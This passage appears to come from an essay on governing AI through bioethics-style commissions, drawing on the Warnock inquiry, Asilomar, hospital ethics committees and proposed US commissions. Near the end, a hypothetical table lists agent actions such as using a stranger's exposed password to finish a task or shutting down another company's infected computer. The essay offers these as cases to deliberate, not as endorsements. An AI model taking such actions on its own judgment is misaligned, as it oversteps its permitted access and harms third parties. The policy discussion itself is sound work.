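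*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes several tools that American courts use for this purpose. Some laws outrank others, as federal law outranks state law. Courts follow earlier rulings. Judges also have conventions for reading texts, such as that "other vehicles" at the end of a list of cars and trucks probably does not include aeroplanes. OpenAI already ranks the rules in its Model Spec. A company could also adopt a system of precedent by promising to follow an outside body's published rulings in later cases of the same kind.

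AI could even make precedents easier to use, since software could search every recorded case before answering a request, while members of a review board rely on their memories. It would still have to find the right analogy, and precedents often allow more than one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, based on an English case about a mother who suffered severe shock at the hospital where her family had been taken after a car crash. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident. A judge could read those rulings as covering everyone whose shock was foreseeable, or only people at the scene. Both readings fit the earlier cases, so the judge needs some further reason to choose between them.

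### Reasons to doubt it

The commissioners could compare research with familiar activities, such as vaccinating a child. For many uses of AI, it is unclear which familiar activity is the right comparison. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine would be fatal. A librarian would give him the reference book without asking why he wanted it. A doctor would ask how he was feeling, and a friend might call his sister. People largely agree about what each of them should do, but to apply that agreement to a chatbot, somebody must first decide which of them it most resembles.

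A single verdict about an AI system can also affect many cultures at once. Hospitals in Tokyo and Boston can follow different customs about telling patients bad news, and a mistake in one does not spread to the other. A company can vary its system's answers by country or let users choose, much as New Jersey lets some religious patients opt out of the brain standard for death. That works fairly well when the answer affects only the person who asked, but badly for a request to write political messages aimed at voters in another country, because those voters did not choose the settings.

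Precedents may also stop applying as AI systems change. A panel might decide that a chatbot may draft an angry letter to a landlord, because the tenant will read it before deciding whether to send it. If a later version can send the letter itself, that reason no longer holds. An AI agent working alone for hours may take thousands of small steps, and there may be no single step that anyone would write up as a case.

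Commercial interests are a further difficulty. In July 2026, the United Nations and its telecommunications agency convened the AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists the commission's co-chairs as the president of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. The other members named at the time included leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with officials and policymakers from several countries. Company leaders made up six of the roughly fourteen people named, close to the researchers' share of the National Commission. But those researchers did not, to the same degree, run institutions whose income depended on their commission's recommendations.

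Scientists have set their own limits before. Jack Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, recalls that geneticists halted some of their experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, the next year to agree on guidelines for resuming them. The researchers set the agenda for guidelines that would govern their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had helped to negotiate the moratorium on fetal research, called their effort "commendable, but…inadequate" because the questions went far beyond the scientists' technical competence.

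### Proposals to copy bioethics

In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding draws lessons for AI from the histories of the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet. Harding, who has worked for a British deputy prime minister, Google and DeepMind, told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone". According to a Morning Star review, she argues that Warnock's committee produced agreed rules during the culture wars of the 1980s, so fertility treatment did not become a target of political attacks in Britain as it did in the United States.

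The same reviewer objected that the "we" in Harding's book is official society, and that the labour movement does not appear in it. Canon Mike Williams, in *Book Review*, doubted that one country's example could guide a global industry, and thought Britain had taken too long for its experience to suit a fast-moving technology. He was more persuaded by the internet, where engineers created open standards that no company or state owned. Both reviewers support Harding's view that the public should have a say in regulating AI.

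In January 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked the British government for an inquiry like Warnock's. She said that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, studies what AI models do, not what they should do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). When she repeated the request later that month, the minister replied that the institute already examined the implications of AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new government committee on AI after a warning from the institute. According to UA.News, he also proposed four principles, including transparency and independent checks on developers.

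Mary Warnock settled the law on embryo research for a long time, but not the moral argument, and her success owed little to agreement on cases. The historian Duncan Wilson, in Progress Educational Trust's *Mary Warnock at 100*, credits her pragmatism, her search for compromise and her position as an outsider with no connection to embryology. According to the Trust, she proposed a limit of a fixed number of days because she knew that a successful law depends on certainty. An inspector can count days, and an AI commission that wanted to copy her would have to find a limit for AI systems that is as easy to measure and that both sides could accept.

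Carissa Véliz, in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, wants technology companies to copy medicine's codes, its ethics committees and its respect for patients' autonomy. Every company would have a committee with at least one technologist, ethicist, lawyer, risk expert and member of the public. The committee would consider concerns from employees and users case by case, and could block grossly unethical projects. In less clear cases an executive could ignore its advice, but would bear more of the blame if things went wrong. Véliz also proposes publicly funded committees to supervise the company ones and take the hardest cases.

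Her higher committees would take disputed cases, which American hospital ethics committees have nowhere to send. Their members would also need secure jobs, as she recognizes, since Google was able to dissolve its outside council within days. She concedes that digital technology is more political than medicine and more dominated by private interests. A harder problem for her plan is that company committees would probably differ on similar cases, as hospital committees often have.

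*From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) reports the criticism that principles modelled on medical ethics hide disagreements and give little help with trade-offs. Nyrup looks instead to public health ethics and to values that govern how people make decisions. Public health may be the closer comparison for a chatbot, since rules about vaccination and rules about what a chatbot says both affect a whole population rather than one patient.

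Baird wants Congress to create a bipartisan AI commission with public and private members, modelled on American commissions of inquiry. She cites the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11 as earlier occasions when commissions built consensus quickly. But the September 11 commission investigated an attack that every member condemned, while an AI commission would have to judge many things that have not happened yet.

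### What would a commission on the 1974 model take up first?

Such a commission might have eleven members, no more than five of them with ties to companies that build or sell AI. Congress would name its subjects, set an early deadline for the most urgent one, and require an official to respond. It could improve on the original by giving seats to people affected by AI systems.

A sensible first subject would be what AI agents may do on a computer without asking a person. The subject is limited, recent break-ins have supplied clear examples of wrongdoing, and members could watch agents at work. They could start with clear cases and move towards harder ones, as in these hypothetical examples:

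| Action by an agent | Familiar comparison | Possible ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a user's duplicate photos to a folder she can restore | An assistant tidying a desk | Allow |
| Pays a bill that the user did not mention | An employee spending the firm's money | Ask first |
| Uses a stranger's exposed password to finish a task | Entering a house with a lost key | Forbid |
| Shuts down another company's infected computer to stop an attack from spreading | Breaking down a door to put out a fire | Send to a national body |

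The third ruling would probably win wide agreement. The fourth is harder because the harm to the other company might be much smaller than the harm prevented, as in the commissioners' example of an epidemic. Members could disagree about that case and still agree on who should decide it and how quickly.

The commission could then consider groups less able to protect themselves. The 1974 law named children and prisoners, and a new one might name children who use chatbots as companions, and employees or prisoners whose supervisors monitor them with AI. The European Union's ban on emotion recognition in offices and schools would give members a precedent. They could also reuse the National Commission's distinction between a parent's permission and a child's assent.

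Members would have to leave aside whether to slow the development of advanced AI, as the commissioners left aside whether abortion was wrong. Some people would refuse. Someone who believes the most advanced systems should not exist may see rules for their use as making them respectable. Dissenters on the fetal tissue panel had a similar objection to using tissue from abortions. If the commission excluded such people, its members would agree more easily, but their agreement would carry less weight with the people most worried about AI.

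Congress would also have to protect the national body that decides the hard cases. When the health department closed the Ethics Advisory Board, research that needed the board's approval could not get federal money. But if the rules for AI let companies proceed until the national body ruled against them, closing it could leave nobody to stop them.
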